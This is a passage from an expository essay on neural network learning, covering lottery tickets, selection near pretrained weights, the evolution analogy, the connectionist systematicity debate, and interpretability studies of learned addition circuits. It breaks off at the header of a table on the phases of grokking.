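If *q* is one in a million and *S* is ten million, this probability is about 0.005 per cent, and every extra connection doubles *S*. The formula treats subnetworks as independent draws, but they share weights, so it gives only an intuition. Proofs followed in 2020. *LotteryCodec* (2025) reports that they showed one can prune a sufficiently large random network until it behaves almost identically to any given target network of a common type, and that later proofs greatly reduced the size required.

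The first premise therefore holds for large enough networks. But the proofs apply to any target network, so a random network that contains a good classifier of cats and dogs also contains one that labels every cat a dog. The existence of a good subnetwork can't explain why training arrives at it rather than a bad one.

### Whether ordinary training finds them

Frankle and Carbin suggested that gradient descent "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights", but they called this an untested conjecture. Their experiments couldn't confirm it, because the mask that selected the subset came from a network they had already trained.

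Zhou and colleagues showed that such a mask carries over some of the training, and concluded that "masking is training". A weight that shrinks during training is likely to end up small, so the mask sets it to zero, which moves it in the same direction training moved it. When they froze the removed weights at their starting values instead of at zero, the networks usually did worse. They then set a removed weight to zero only if it had shrunk in training, and otherwise left it at its starting value. These networks did as well as the original tickets, or better when few weights remained.

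The masks that need no trained weights come from training too. In the method of Ramanujan and colleagues, every connection has a score, and only the connections with the highest scores in each layer are switched on. The scores change by this rule:

change in score = −step size × error signal of the receiving unit × activation of the sending unit × weight

Except for the weight term at the end, this is the ordinary update for a weight, and backpropagation supplies the error signals. The method selects from connections that already existed, but it does so by calculating which ones would help, including those currently switched off, rather than by trying out different subnetworks and keeping the best.

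Larger networks are a further problem for the conjecture. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, explain that in deeper networks the procedure works only if the remaining weights are reset to their values from slightly after the start of training. For ResNet-20, a network of modest size, they used the weights after 3,000 updates, or seven and a half passes through the data. The weights change during those early updates, so the resulting tickets are partly a product of training, even if, as a defender of selection could argue, the selection also happens then.

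If the tickets were recognisable at the start, researchers should be able to pick them out before training. Several methods try to do this by estimating how much each weight matters. Arora and Teuscher compared them on ResNet-20, keeping only 1.44 per cent of its weights. Three well-known methods reached between 63 and 70 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the slow procedure of repeated training and pruning reached 81 per cent. Randomly shuffling which weights these methods keep within each layer does little to lower accuracy, so they seem to identify how many weights each layer should keep, but not which ones. Arora and Teuscher's own method reached 80 per cent with about a tenth of the computation, but it uses gradients and searches in a partly trained network.

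Recent assessments of the lottery ticket hypothesis are cautious. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) judges that finding tickets before training remains impractical, and that the hypothesis has been more useful as a source of ideas about small networks. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) accepts that training resembles identifying an existing subnetwork where researchers have found tickets, but notes that the evidence is not universal and depends on the network's design.

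The best evidence for selection comes from networks simple enough to interpret. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained small networks to detect whether any of several conditions held, where each condition required four particular inputs to be on together. In one useful pattern, a hidden unit responds positively to all four inputs of a condition. They knew the useful patterns in advance, so they could measure how close each unit was to one before training.

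Training completed some of the patterns that started out nearly right and dropped others that had looked just as promising. The dropped patterns were mostly on units that already served many conditions. This is selection, because several candidates competed and one won. It resembles the competition between two paths in the previous section, where the path that started stronger grew faster.

But the candidates were unfinished, so training had to build the rest. In one untrained network, a mask that removed three quarters of the weights created many useful patterns that the full network had lacked. Some patterns moved to different units after training this pruned network. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to toy networks, and nobody can yet make the same measurement in a large language model.

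### Guessing weights near a pretrained model

The case for selection is stronger for pretrained networks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) improved language models by guessing.

1. Make thousands of altered copies of a pretrained model by adding random noise to its weights.
2. Score every copy on a small set of example problems.
3. Keep the best 50 or so and discard the others.
4. Give each new question to all the copies that remain, and take the answer that most of them give.

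Unlike evolution strategies, this method keeps the model's weights fixed and accumulates no changes, so it is pure selection. With 50 copies voting, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies for the same amount of training computation. The comparison favored this method because the models trained with PPO and GRPO gave only one answer per question, and voting improved those models too.

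Gan and Isola's explanation is that a large pretrained model has many specialists close to it, so a random change to its weights has a fair chance of producing one. They found that random changes improved the score more often in larger models, and that a change that helped with one task tended to hurt on others. Some of the specialists' skills were shallow, however. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of one model's accuracy came from problems that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from problems that it had got wrong.

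Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and obtained similar ones without changing any weights. They made each "copy" by adding a fixed set of random numbers to the model's scores for the possible next words, so that one copy might slightly favour "so" over "therefore" on every question. They kept the selection and voting the same.

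On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, altering the scores raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent with 1,000 guesses. Random changes to the weights reached 74.7 per cent with the same number of guesses and 80.7 per cent with 5,000. When both methods had 5,000 guesses, their results did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, so altering the scores is not clearly the better method. But a shift in the preference for certain words can hardly amount to a specialist in mathematics.

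Most of the gain for strong models seems to come from collecting varied answers and voting. Sampling 50 answers from the unaltered model and taking the most common one scored 77.7 per cent. Choosing the best copies helped weaker models more, because their random answers were often too poor for voting to help. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out specialists among the nearby weights, and they tested no language model with more than seven billion weights.

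In both experiments, the model could already produce many of the right answers before any selection. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked for such hidden abilities more directly. They trained one list of numbers for each layer, added it to that layer's activations, and left the model's weights unchanged. Each list is the same for every question, so the original model has to compute any difference between its answers to two questions. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this constant shift raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains extra weights, reached 74.5 per cent.

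This suggests a practical test for selection in a pretrained model. Gröger and colleagues count an ability as already present if a constant shift brings it out on inputs outside the training examples. If the improvement is limited to the examples, the model has memorised them. Pretraining could not have provided arbitrary rules, such as a made-up cipher or a table that pairs words at random. The model could already use a table, but training had to supply the entries.

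Gröger and colleagues also offer an explanation of when random guessing succeeds. For each of nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, they measured how far they could alter the shift before it stopped working. They then made 300 random changes to the weights and tested the best 20 individually, without voting. The search never found a specialist for the behaviours that tolerated the least alteration, and found one in 17 per cent of cases for those that tolerated the most. Random search can therefore bring out an ability when the shift tolerates large alterations, but even then it usually fails, whereas gradient descent found working shifts reliably.

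Later training can select an ability only after pretraining has built it. Gröger and colleagues repeated their test on versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining. After nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a shift already raised accuracy on text classification from 57 to 86 per cent. On science questions, the shifted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens. Whether reinforcement learning also adds new abilities is a separate dispute.

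### Gradient descent and evolution

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that the right comparison for training is natural selection, the best-known process that improves things by choosing among variants. He compares gradient descent to the evolution of a species, and human learning to *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

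If training resembles evolution more than it resembles one person's learning, that would explain several ways in which it differs from human learning. Pretraining takes far more text than any person could read, just as evolution drew on the experience of many generations of ancestors. Training and use are separate phases, like the evolution of a species and the life of one member. A model can pick up a task from a few examples in its input, as a person can, but training the same task into the weights takes far more examples.

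Buckman also makes a mathematical point. Under "a handful of assumptions", he writes, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, so evolution on average does what gradient descent does. He doesn't list the assumptions, but a simple case brings them out. Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 9 and the other half 11, and these animals leave 0.9 and 1.1 offspring each. The average trait rises from 10 to (9 × 0.9 + 11 × 1.1) ÷ 2 = 10.1. In general:

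change in average trait = variance of the trait × slope of fitness ÷ average fitness

Here the variance is 1, the slope is 0.1 and the average fitness is 1, which gives 0.1. The formula depends on several conditions.

- Offspring resemble their parents, apart from mutations that cancel out on average.
- Fitness changes roughly in a straight line over the range of the trait in the population.
- The population is large enough for luck in survival to average out.
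- New mutations replace the variation that selection uses up. Otherwise the variance shrinks and the change slows down.

When selection acts on several traits, the population moves straight up the gradient only if the traits all vary equally and independently. If leg length varies more than fur thickness, selection changes leg length more, even when both matter equally to survival. Genes often affect several traits at once, so real populations rarely meet this condition.

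Even where all the conditions hold, the two processes reach the same direction by different means. Evolution needs a population whose members differ, and its direction depends on which of them survive. Backpropagation calculates the direction from the weights of a single network. Buckman accepts this and describes backpropagation as a much more efficient way to compute the same update. But the difference is decisive against the claim that training is trial and error, because ordinary gradient descent has no population of networks to select from.

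Evolution also differs from pretraining in its feedback. An animal's number of offspring is evaluative feedback, whereas pretraining supplies the right next word. In this respect evolution is closer to reinforcement learning. It is closer still to evolution strategies, which also keep a population of altered networks.

Buckman raises two objections of his own. The number of weights in a large language model exceeds the amount of information human DNA can hold, and at the start of a conversation a model can do far more than a newborn. He suggests that training may store more information in the weights than evolution stores in genes. One likely reason is that the training text records what people learned during their lives, and genes do not.

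Some evidence supports treating learning from examples in the input and learning through fine-tuning as different. Gröger and colleagues found that the two changed a model's activations differently, and that the changes from examples in the input varied more from one question to the next. Gan and Isola compare pretraining to the Baldwin effect, the idea that evolution favours animals that can quickly learn what they need. Pretraining similarly produces weights that need only small changes to perform many tasks, although this is not its training objective.

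The comparison with evolution also counts against the claim that learning only strengthens what already existed. Natural selection can only act on existing animals in any one generation, but over many generations new mutations add to earlier successes and can produce an eye that no early ancestor had. Gradient descent accumulates changes in the same way, because each update starts from the weights that the last one left. Gan and Isola's guesses don't build on one another, and when Gan and Isola started from networks without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size they tried.

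## The connectionist dispute over associations and representations

Gradient descent gives a network new abilities, but this does not settle what the network has learned. It may have learned links between inputs and outputs, like the bonds that Thorndike thought formed between a cat's situation and its response. Or it may have developed its own representation of the input, which it uses to compute the output. In the 1980s, most *connectionists*, researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks, believed that networks developed such representations. Their critics thought they had revived an old theory of learning that psychology had been right to give up.

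An *association* is a link through which one state tends to bring about another. Its strength depends on how often the two have occurred together, or on how often reward has followed. A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, such as a person's age, and that the system uses to produce its behaviour.

Associations and representations can go together. For David Hume and other British philosophers, associations linked ideas in the mind, so someone who had often seen smoke with fire would think of fire on seeing smoke. The behaviourists of the early twentieth century instead treated association as a link between a physical stimulus and a movement, and left out any mental process in between, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* explains. Critics could therefore make two different charges against connectionism. The behaviourist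 charge was that nothing between a network's input and output matters to the explanation. The associationist charge was that networks may have representations, but all a representation can do is call up another.

### The family-tree network

Rumelhart and colleagues claimed in 1986 that hidden units come to represent task features that nobody specified. One of their main examples was a network that learned about two twelve-person families, one English and one Italian. The family trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. The network had to learn 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as "Colin, father, James".

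The network had one input unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. To ask who Colin's father is, the experimenters switched on the units for Colin and "father", and the network had to activate the output unit for James. Because each person had a separate input unit, the inputs contained no information about anyone's nationality or age, and Colin's unit was no more similar to his sister's than to any Italian's.

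The 24 units for people fed a group of six hidden units, and the 12 units for relationships fed another six. Two more hidden layers, of 12 and 6 units, came before the output. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times. After each update they shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent, so that weights that did little to reduce the error approached zero and the rest were easier to interpret.

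They then examined the weights leading into the six hidden units for people. Unit 1 mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, and unit 6 their branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so the network represented each English person in almost the same way as their Italian counterpart.

These features are useful because family relationships follow patterns. For example, a person's father is one generation above them and has the same nationality. A network that encodes generation and nationality can apply this pattern to everyone instead of learning each person's father separately. What it learns about one family also helps with the other. The network got the right answer for all four facts left out of training.

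The weights are better evidence than the test, which had only four questions. The shortage of hidden units can't by itself explain what they encoded, because six units that are each on or off can form 64 patterns, enough to give each of the 24 people their own arbitrary code. However, Rumelhart and colleagues described only three of the six units in detail, and they judged what these encoded by looking at the weights.

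A network can spread a representation across many units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. NETtalk distinguished consonants from vowels, but no unit was responsible for either. Each category had a characteristic pattern of activity across all the hidden units, which researchers call a *distributed representation*.

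### Papert's charge of behaviourism

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, had written *Perceptrons* (1969) with Minsky, a book on what single-layer networks can and can't do. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) described the new movement as "behaviorism in computer's clothing". His example was a small network that needed 2,232 presentations to learn to tell whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, were different. Papert pointed out that the training consisted only of a stimulus, a response and a feedback signal, so a strict behaviourist could have carried it out without thinking about what was inside the network.

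That is true of the person running the experiment, but not of the learning algorithm. Backpropagation uses the activation of every unit and the values of the weights that its signal passes through, and a psychologist training a rat has access to nothing comparable. In this task, the first input is on in half the cases where the two inputs differ and in half the cases where they are the same, so a direct link from it to the answer is useless. The same is true of the second input. The network therefore needs a hidden unit that responds to the two in combination.

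Papert had a further worry about the 2,232 presentations. The network had to learn to output yes for both "one, zero" and "zero, one", and either task would have been much easier alone. He and Minsky had proved for perceptrons that combining tasks in one network can multiply the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor. In a chapter they added to the 1988 reissue of *Perceptrons*, they warned that connectionists had tested their methods only on toy problems and had no theory showing that the methods would work on realistic ones.

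In the same chapter, Minsky and Papert complained that many connectionists mistook backpropagation for a new kind of learning, when it is only a way to compute a gradient. Training with it is still *hill climbing*, in which a learner takes small steps, each improving its score, and may end up on a minor peak. They were right about both the method and the risk. But networks with billions of weights now write fluent text, so the method has scaled much better than their warning suggested. Hill climbing also describes only how training changes the weights, and doesn't determine whether the result is a set of simple links or something more organised.

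### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The most influential criticism came in 1988 from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they accepted that networks have representations but objected that these representations have no parts. They defended what they called the Classical view, on which thinking resembles a computer's manipulation of symbols and thoughts are structured like sentences.

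They illustrated the difference with the inference from "A and B" to "A". A Classical machine writes down the expression "A&B", which contains "A" as a part, and a single rule lets it copy out the first part of any such expression. A connectionist machine has a node (a unit or group of units) labelled "A&B" with a link to a node labelled "A". The node doesn't have the parts its label has, and the machine would work the same way under any other label. Someone could therefore build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that no human mind has gaps like this.

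Their main argument is about what they called the *systematicity* of thought. Their example was "John loves the girl", which most later writers shorten to "John loves Mary".

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Learning a language is not like memorising a phrase book, where it is possible to know one sentence and have no idea how to say a closely related one.
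2. This can't be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The best explanation is that the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. Whoever can form one thought already has everything needed to form the other.
4. Representations in a connectionist network have no such parts. They are related only by cause and effect, since activity in one raises or lowers activity in another.
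5. A network could therefore represent that John loves Mary and be unable to represent that Mary loves John.
6. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, although the brain could still be a network on which a symbol system runs, much as a computer program runs on electronic circuits.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the argument also applied to creatures without language. They were willing to bet that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

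They thought connectionism had this weakness because its account of learning was associationist. Training adjusts the weights until the network's behaviour matches the statistics of its experience. Hidden units let it detect more abstract statistics than earlier networks could, but what it learns still depends on how often things occur together.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that adding structured representations would not be enough to solve the problem. Hume's ideas had parts, as pictures do, but association can only change how likely one idea is to follow another. An associationist with structured representations therefore has "the can but not the opener". They thought Hume cheated when he got around this by also giving the mind an imagination, which could take ideas apart and recombine them, for example by joining a horn to a horse to make a unicorn.

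### Smolensky's answer

Many connectionists rejected the fourth step. Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had tried many times to build structured representations in networks, so whether to have them could not be the main point of disagreement.

The best-known attempt was by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In his *tensor product* method, each word has a list of numbers, and so does each role that a word can play in a sentence. To put a word in a role, the network multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list. It then adds up the results for all the words. Suppose the lists are:

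- John: (1, 2)
- Mary: (3, 1)
- the one who loves: (1, 1)
- the one who is loved: (1, −1)

With John as the one who loves, the multiplication gives (1, 1, 2, 2). With Mary as the one who is loved, it gives (3, −3, 1, −1). The sum of the two represents "John loves Mary":

John loves Mary = (4, −2, 3, 1)

Exchanging the roles gives a different list:

Mary loves John = (4, 2, 3, −1)

The network can recover the parts from either list. To find who loves, it averages the first two numbers and then the last two. This gives (1, 2), which is John, for the first sentence and (3, 1), which is Mary, for the second. To find who is loved, it takes half the difference between the numbers in each pair, which gives Mary for the first sentence and John for the second.

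None of the four numbers stands for John or for Mary. The 4 in the first list is the sum of a 1 from John and a 3 from Mary. Yet the whole pattern represents both people and their roles, and a network that can form one sentence this way has what it needs to form the other. This is a strong reply to the claim that activity in a network can't have constituents, at least if information about the parts is enough. Some philosophers also require the parts themselves to be present whenever the whole is, as the written word "John" is present in the written sentence.

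Rowlands (1994), in *Connectionism and the language of thought*, disputes Fodor and Pylyshyn's position, which he describes as a dilemma for connectionists. If a network's representations have no structure, connectionism is mere associationism and can explain little of human thought. If they do have structure, the network only shows how to implement a symbol system and reveals nothing new about thinking.

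### Whether networks have to be systematic

In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that connectionism has to explain why human thought is always systematic, not just show that a network can be. One can train a network to handle both sentences about John and Mary, or only one of them. Since connectionism allows either, it doesn't explain why people can always handle both. Smolensky's method is open to this objection too, because its designer chooses how to combine words and roles. It shows that a network can hold structured representations, but not that training would produce them.

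Critics answered that symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can write rules for a Classical machine that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". David Chalmers added in 1993 that the argument would rule out every neural network, including one that implements a symbol system. Since the brain is a neural network, it would follow that people can't think systematically.

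The networks of Saxe and colleagues help clarify what an explanation could look like. The same wiring handled untrained routes when the random starting weights were small and failed when they were large, so Fodor and McLaughlin were right that the wiring does not guarantee the result. But the success with small weights was not an accident, because the shared pathway learned faster than the separate ones. In this case the explanation lies in the training as well as in the network's design.

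How much systematicity a network shows also depends on the test. The philosopher Robert Hadley pointed out that recognising "Mary loves John" for the first time is fairly easy if "Mary" has already been the subject of other sentences. He asked for networks that could do it when "Mary" had never appeared as a subject. A 2018 study by Loula, Baroni and Lake, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, trained networks to carry out commands such as "jump around left". The networks then correctly carried out "jump around right", which had not appeared in training. They did very poorly on commands longer or shorter than those in training, which suggests that they had not learned a general way to combine the words.

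### The past tense of English verbs

A related dispute was about whether networks can learn rules. In 1986, Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. Most verbs add "-ed", but many common ones are irregular, such as "go", which becomes "went". The usual explanation was that speakers know a rule and a list of exceptions. The network had only weights that linked the sounds of a verb to the sounds of its past tense, with no rule or list.

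Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on a set of verbs that included many irregular ones, then on 460 mostly regular verbs. The network learned these in about 200 rounds and did fairly well on new verbs. It also picked up patterns among the exceptions, such as "blow" and "blew" alongside "fly" and "flew". Partway through training it began to produce forms like "broked", and later stopped. Children go through a well-known stage of making similar mistakes, so a single process appeared to account for the rule, the exceptions and that stage.

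In 1988, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince pointed out that the network did badly on some new regular verbs. An English speaker can add "-ed" to any verb, however odd it sounds, but the network relied on similarity to verbs it had been trained on. They concluded that networks are good at associating patterns but limited in learning general rules. The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks, because the mistakes appeared when the experimenters switched to a set with more regular verbs.

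Both sides drew conclusions about networks in general from this one, but it had no trained hidden units. Its only adjustable weights formed a single layer between representations that its designers had fixed in advance, and it learned by a rule like the perceptron's. Its successes show how much association alone can do, but they and its failures don't show what a network can learn when training also shapes its representations, as in the family-tree network.

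### A simple rule with a structured result

The dispute combined the question of whether a network learns by association with the separate question of whether what it has learned works by association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* treats associationism about learning and associationism about thinking as separate theories, so someone can hold one without the other.

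Backpropagation is associative in some ways. It changes a weight in proportion to the product of the sending unit's activation and the receiving unit's error signal, so what a network learns depends on what occurs together in training. But the error signal also depends on how the receiving unit affects the rest of the network, which the older theories did not include. Pretraining and supervised training are both associative in Fodor and Pylyshyn's broad sense, which covers any learning that depends on frequencies.

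The result need not be a set of simple associations. A second network by Rumelhart and colleagues had a row of six inputs, each on or off, and had to detect whether the pattern was symmetrical about the middle. This task extends Papert's example because it requires checking three pairs of inputs instead of one.

No single input is associated with the right answer. Of the 64 possible patterns, 8 are symmetrical. Each input is on in 32 of them, and 4 of those are symmetrical, so the chance of symmetry is one in eight whether the input is on or off. A learner that only counted how often each input occurred with each answer could not learn to tell symmetrical patterns from the rest.

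After 1,425 passes through the 64 patterns, the network had solved the problem with two hidden units. The weights from the six inputs to one of them were roughly in these proportions:

4, −1, 2, −2, 1, −4

Weights at equal distances from the middle are equal and opposite. If the pattern is symmetrical, each input that is on cancels its partner. For the pattern on, off, on, on, off, on, the total is 4 + 2 − 2 − 4 = 0. If the last input is off instead, the total is 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. The sizes of the weights also give each of the eight possible left halves a different total, from −1 to 6, so only its mirror image on the right can cancel it.

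The second hidden unit has the same weights with opposite signs. If the pattern is symmetrical, both hidden units stay off and the output stays on. Otherwise, one of them receives a positive total input and switches the output off. In effect, the network gives each half of the pattern a code number and checks whether the two numbers are equal. Rumelhart and colleagues had specified only the right answer for each pattern, and the random starting weights did not contain this comparison.

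The network trained on all 64 patterns, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well it would handle new ones, and it could not apply its method to a row of eight inputs. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also reply that comparing two halves of a pattern is much simpler than representing who loves whom. But the example refutes the assumption that a learning rule based on statistics can produce only links between individual inputs and outputs.

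### What connectionist models learn

Hanson and Burr's *What connectionist models learn* (1990) is mainly about how learning and representation affect each other. They argued that connectionism was distinctive because it let researchers study this interaction systematically, not because of its distributed representations, its lack of explicit rules or its resemblance to the brain. They supported this by analysing several large networks after training.

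Other researchers published commentaries with the article. In one of these, *Problems of extension, representation, and computational irreducibility*, Suppes (1990) found many of the article's detailed observations useful but was uneasy about its vague concept of representation. He wanted a formal theory specifying which structures in the network match which structures in the task. With the family-tree network, one can come fairly close to this for generations and nationalities by comparing a unit's weights with the actual family tree.

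Even a close match may not be enough to show that a unit is a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey argued in 1997 that the representations people attribute to a network may play no part in a proper explanation of its behaviour. For example, a unit might be active for the older generation even though the rest of the network makes no use of that activity. Showing that the unit is a representation in the full sense requires evidence that the network uses it, such as a change in the answers when an experimenter alters the unit's activity.

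In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word of a sentence, in the experiment of that period most like today's language models. The sentences used 23 words and a small part of English grammar. In "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats runs", "runs" has to agree with "man", although the nearest noun is "cats". A network that relied on associations between neighbouring words would favour "run". Elman's network fed the previous activity of its hidden units back in with each new word, which gave it a memory of the sentence so far. After training, it activated only grammatical continuations, even for sentences that were not in its training data. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that it could not do the same with words outside its vocabulary, and concluded that it had associated instances without learning an abstract rule.

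Pretraining uses the same task with far more text. It also fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's description of associative learning, because the model's probabilities come to reflect how often words follow one another in different contexts. In its July 2025 revision, the encyclopedia's entry *Associationist Theories of Thought* (Mandelbaum and Millière, 2025) describes associationism as a group of related but separable theses that share a commitment to "a certain arationality of thought". Roughly, this means that one thought follows another because of the thinker's history, not because the first is a reason for the second.

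If the theses are separable, we can't determine how a language model produces its answers from how it learns. Suppose a model reads "Blick loves Dax", where both names are newly invented, and correctly answers that Dax is the one loved. It may have bound each name to a role, as in Smolensky's method, or it may have used a shortcut such as picking the name after the verb. A model using only that shortcut would wrongly answer Blick if the sentence were "Dax is loved by Blick", but it could have learned another shortcut for such sentences. To find out which method a model uses, researchers have to examine and alter its activity while it answers.

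## What interpretability finds inside networks as they train

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a network when it produces an answer. Researchers look for features, the properties of the input that a network encodes in its activity, and for circuits, groups of features and connections that together carry out a computation. They can train a small program, called a probe, to read a property from a model's activations, but Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, points out that this shows only a correlation. To meet Ramsey's objection that the network may not use the property, researchers alter one part of a proposed circuit while the model runs and check whether the answer changes as they predicted from the circuit.

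Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial language model. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found features for Texas active between those for Dallas and those for Austin, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. To test whether the model gets to Austin by way of Texas, they replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", California's capital.

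### Superposition

Features are hard to find because most units in a language model respond to several unrelated things. This is probably due to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature is then a pattern across several units, and each unit belongs to several patterns.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be negative, and has to encode three features. It can use the pattern (1, 0) for the first feature, (−0.5, 0.87) for the second and (−0.5, −0.87) for the third. A later rectified linear unit can detect the first feature with weights of 1 and 0. Its weighted sum is 1 when only the first feature is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is, and it outputs zero when the sum is negative. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If the first and second are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87),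 and the detector outputs 0.5 instead of 1.

Superposition makes it hard to single out "the path that did it". The first unit in this layer takes part in all three features, so knowing that it was active when the network gave a good answer doesn't show which feature helped. Changing one of its outgoing weights also affects how the network handles all three. A path from unit to unit therefore rarely corresponds to one step of a computation.

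Researchers often separate the features by training a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool with 30 million features.

### A network that adds by rotation

One of the best-understood learned circuits is in a small network that adds. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a one-layer *transformer*, a small version of the design behind today's language models. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the input, and other layers process it at each position. The researchers used supervised training, giving the network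 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers with their correct answers, and kept the rest for testing.

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. Adding the angles gives 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. The network learned to do this on five circles at once.

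1. The first weights turn each number *a* into a position on each circle, given by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). These values rise and fall in waves as *a* increases. The angle *w* between successive numbers is *k* full turns divided by 113, and the five circles had *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention layer and the layer after it combine the positions of *a* and *b*, following two standard identities from trigonometry:

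   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the last weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This equals 1, its highest value, when *c* is right.
4. The network adds up the results from the five circles, and the answer with the highest total becomes the most probable.

A network that used only one circle would be prone to mistakes. With *k* = 14, an answer that is too high by eight scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong answer scores about 1.4.

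Nanda and colleagues checked the circuit by removing frequencies from the output. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, while removing every frequency except these five reduced it by 70 per cent. When they instead removed the ten patterns of hidden activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. The description isn't complete, since 79 of the 512 hidden units didn't closely fit a wave of a single frequency.

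The training examples contained only pairs of numbers and their sums, so none of them showed the network this method. The circuit also treats every pair the same way, including pairs that were not in training, although Fodor and Pylyshyn would want to see this beyond a single operation on 113 numbers.

Similar networks don't always learn the same circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings has produced different circuits. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves and the same identities even in a very different kind of network, an image generator that does modular addition with pictures of numbers.

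### Parallel routes in a language model

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add as part of learning to handle text in general. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

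When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They traced its activity for the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. In their explanation, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence of the method it learned in training.

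Neither route produces 95 alone, so a correct answer can't be credited to a single path. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. Replacing the 6-and-9 feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. An update that strengthened the 6-and-9 feature because of an arithmetic problem could therefore change how the model dates citations.

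In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They proposed that the models add by rotation, as the small network does. A helix repeats as it rises, so it could hold both a number's last digit and its approximate size. The two accounts may therefore partly describe the same thing, but they come from different models and different tools.

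### How the addition circuit forms

The small network showed a delay known as *grokking*. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs for thousands more passes through the training data. Then, after about 10,000 passes, it quickly became almost perfect on those too.

Nanda and colleagues used what they knew about the finished circuit to look for it earlier in training. They measured the loss with only the five key frequencies left in the output. This loss falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task. They also measured the loss on the training pairs with only those five frequencies removed, and this loss rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for those pairs.

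| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on training pairs | Loss on test pairs | Loss with only the key frequencies | Training loss without the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
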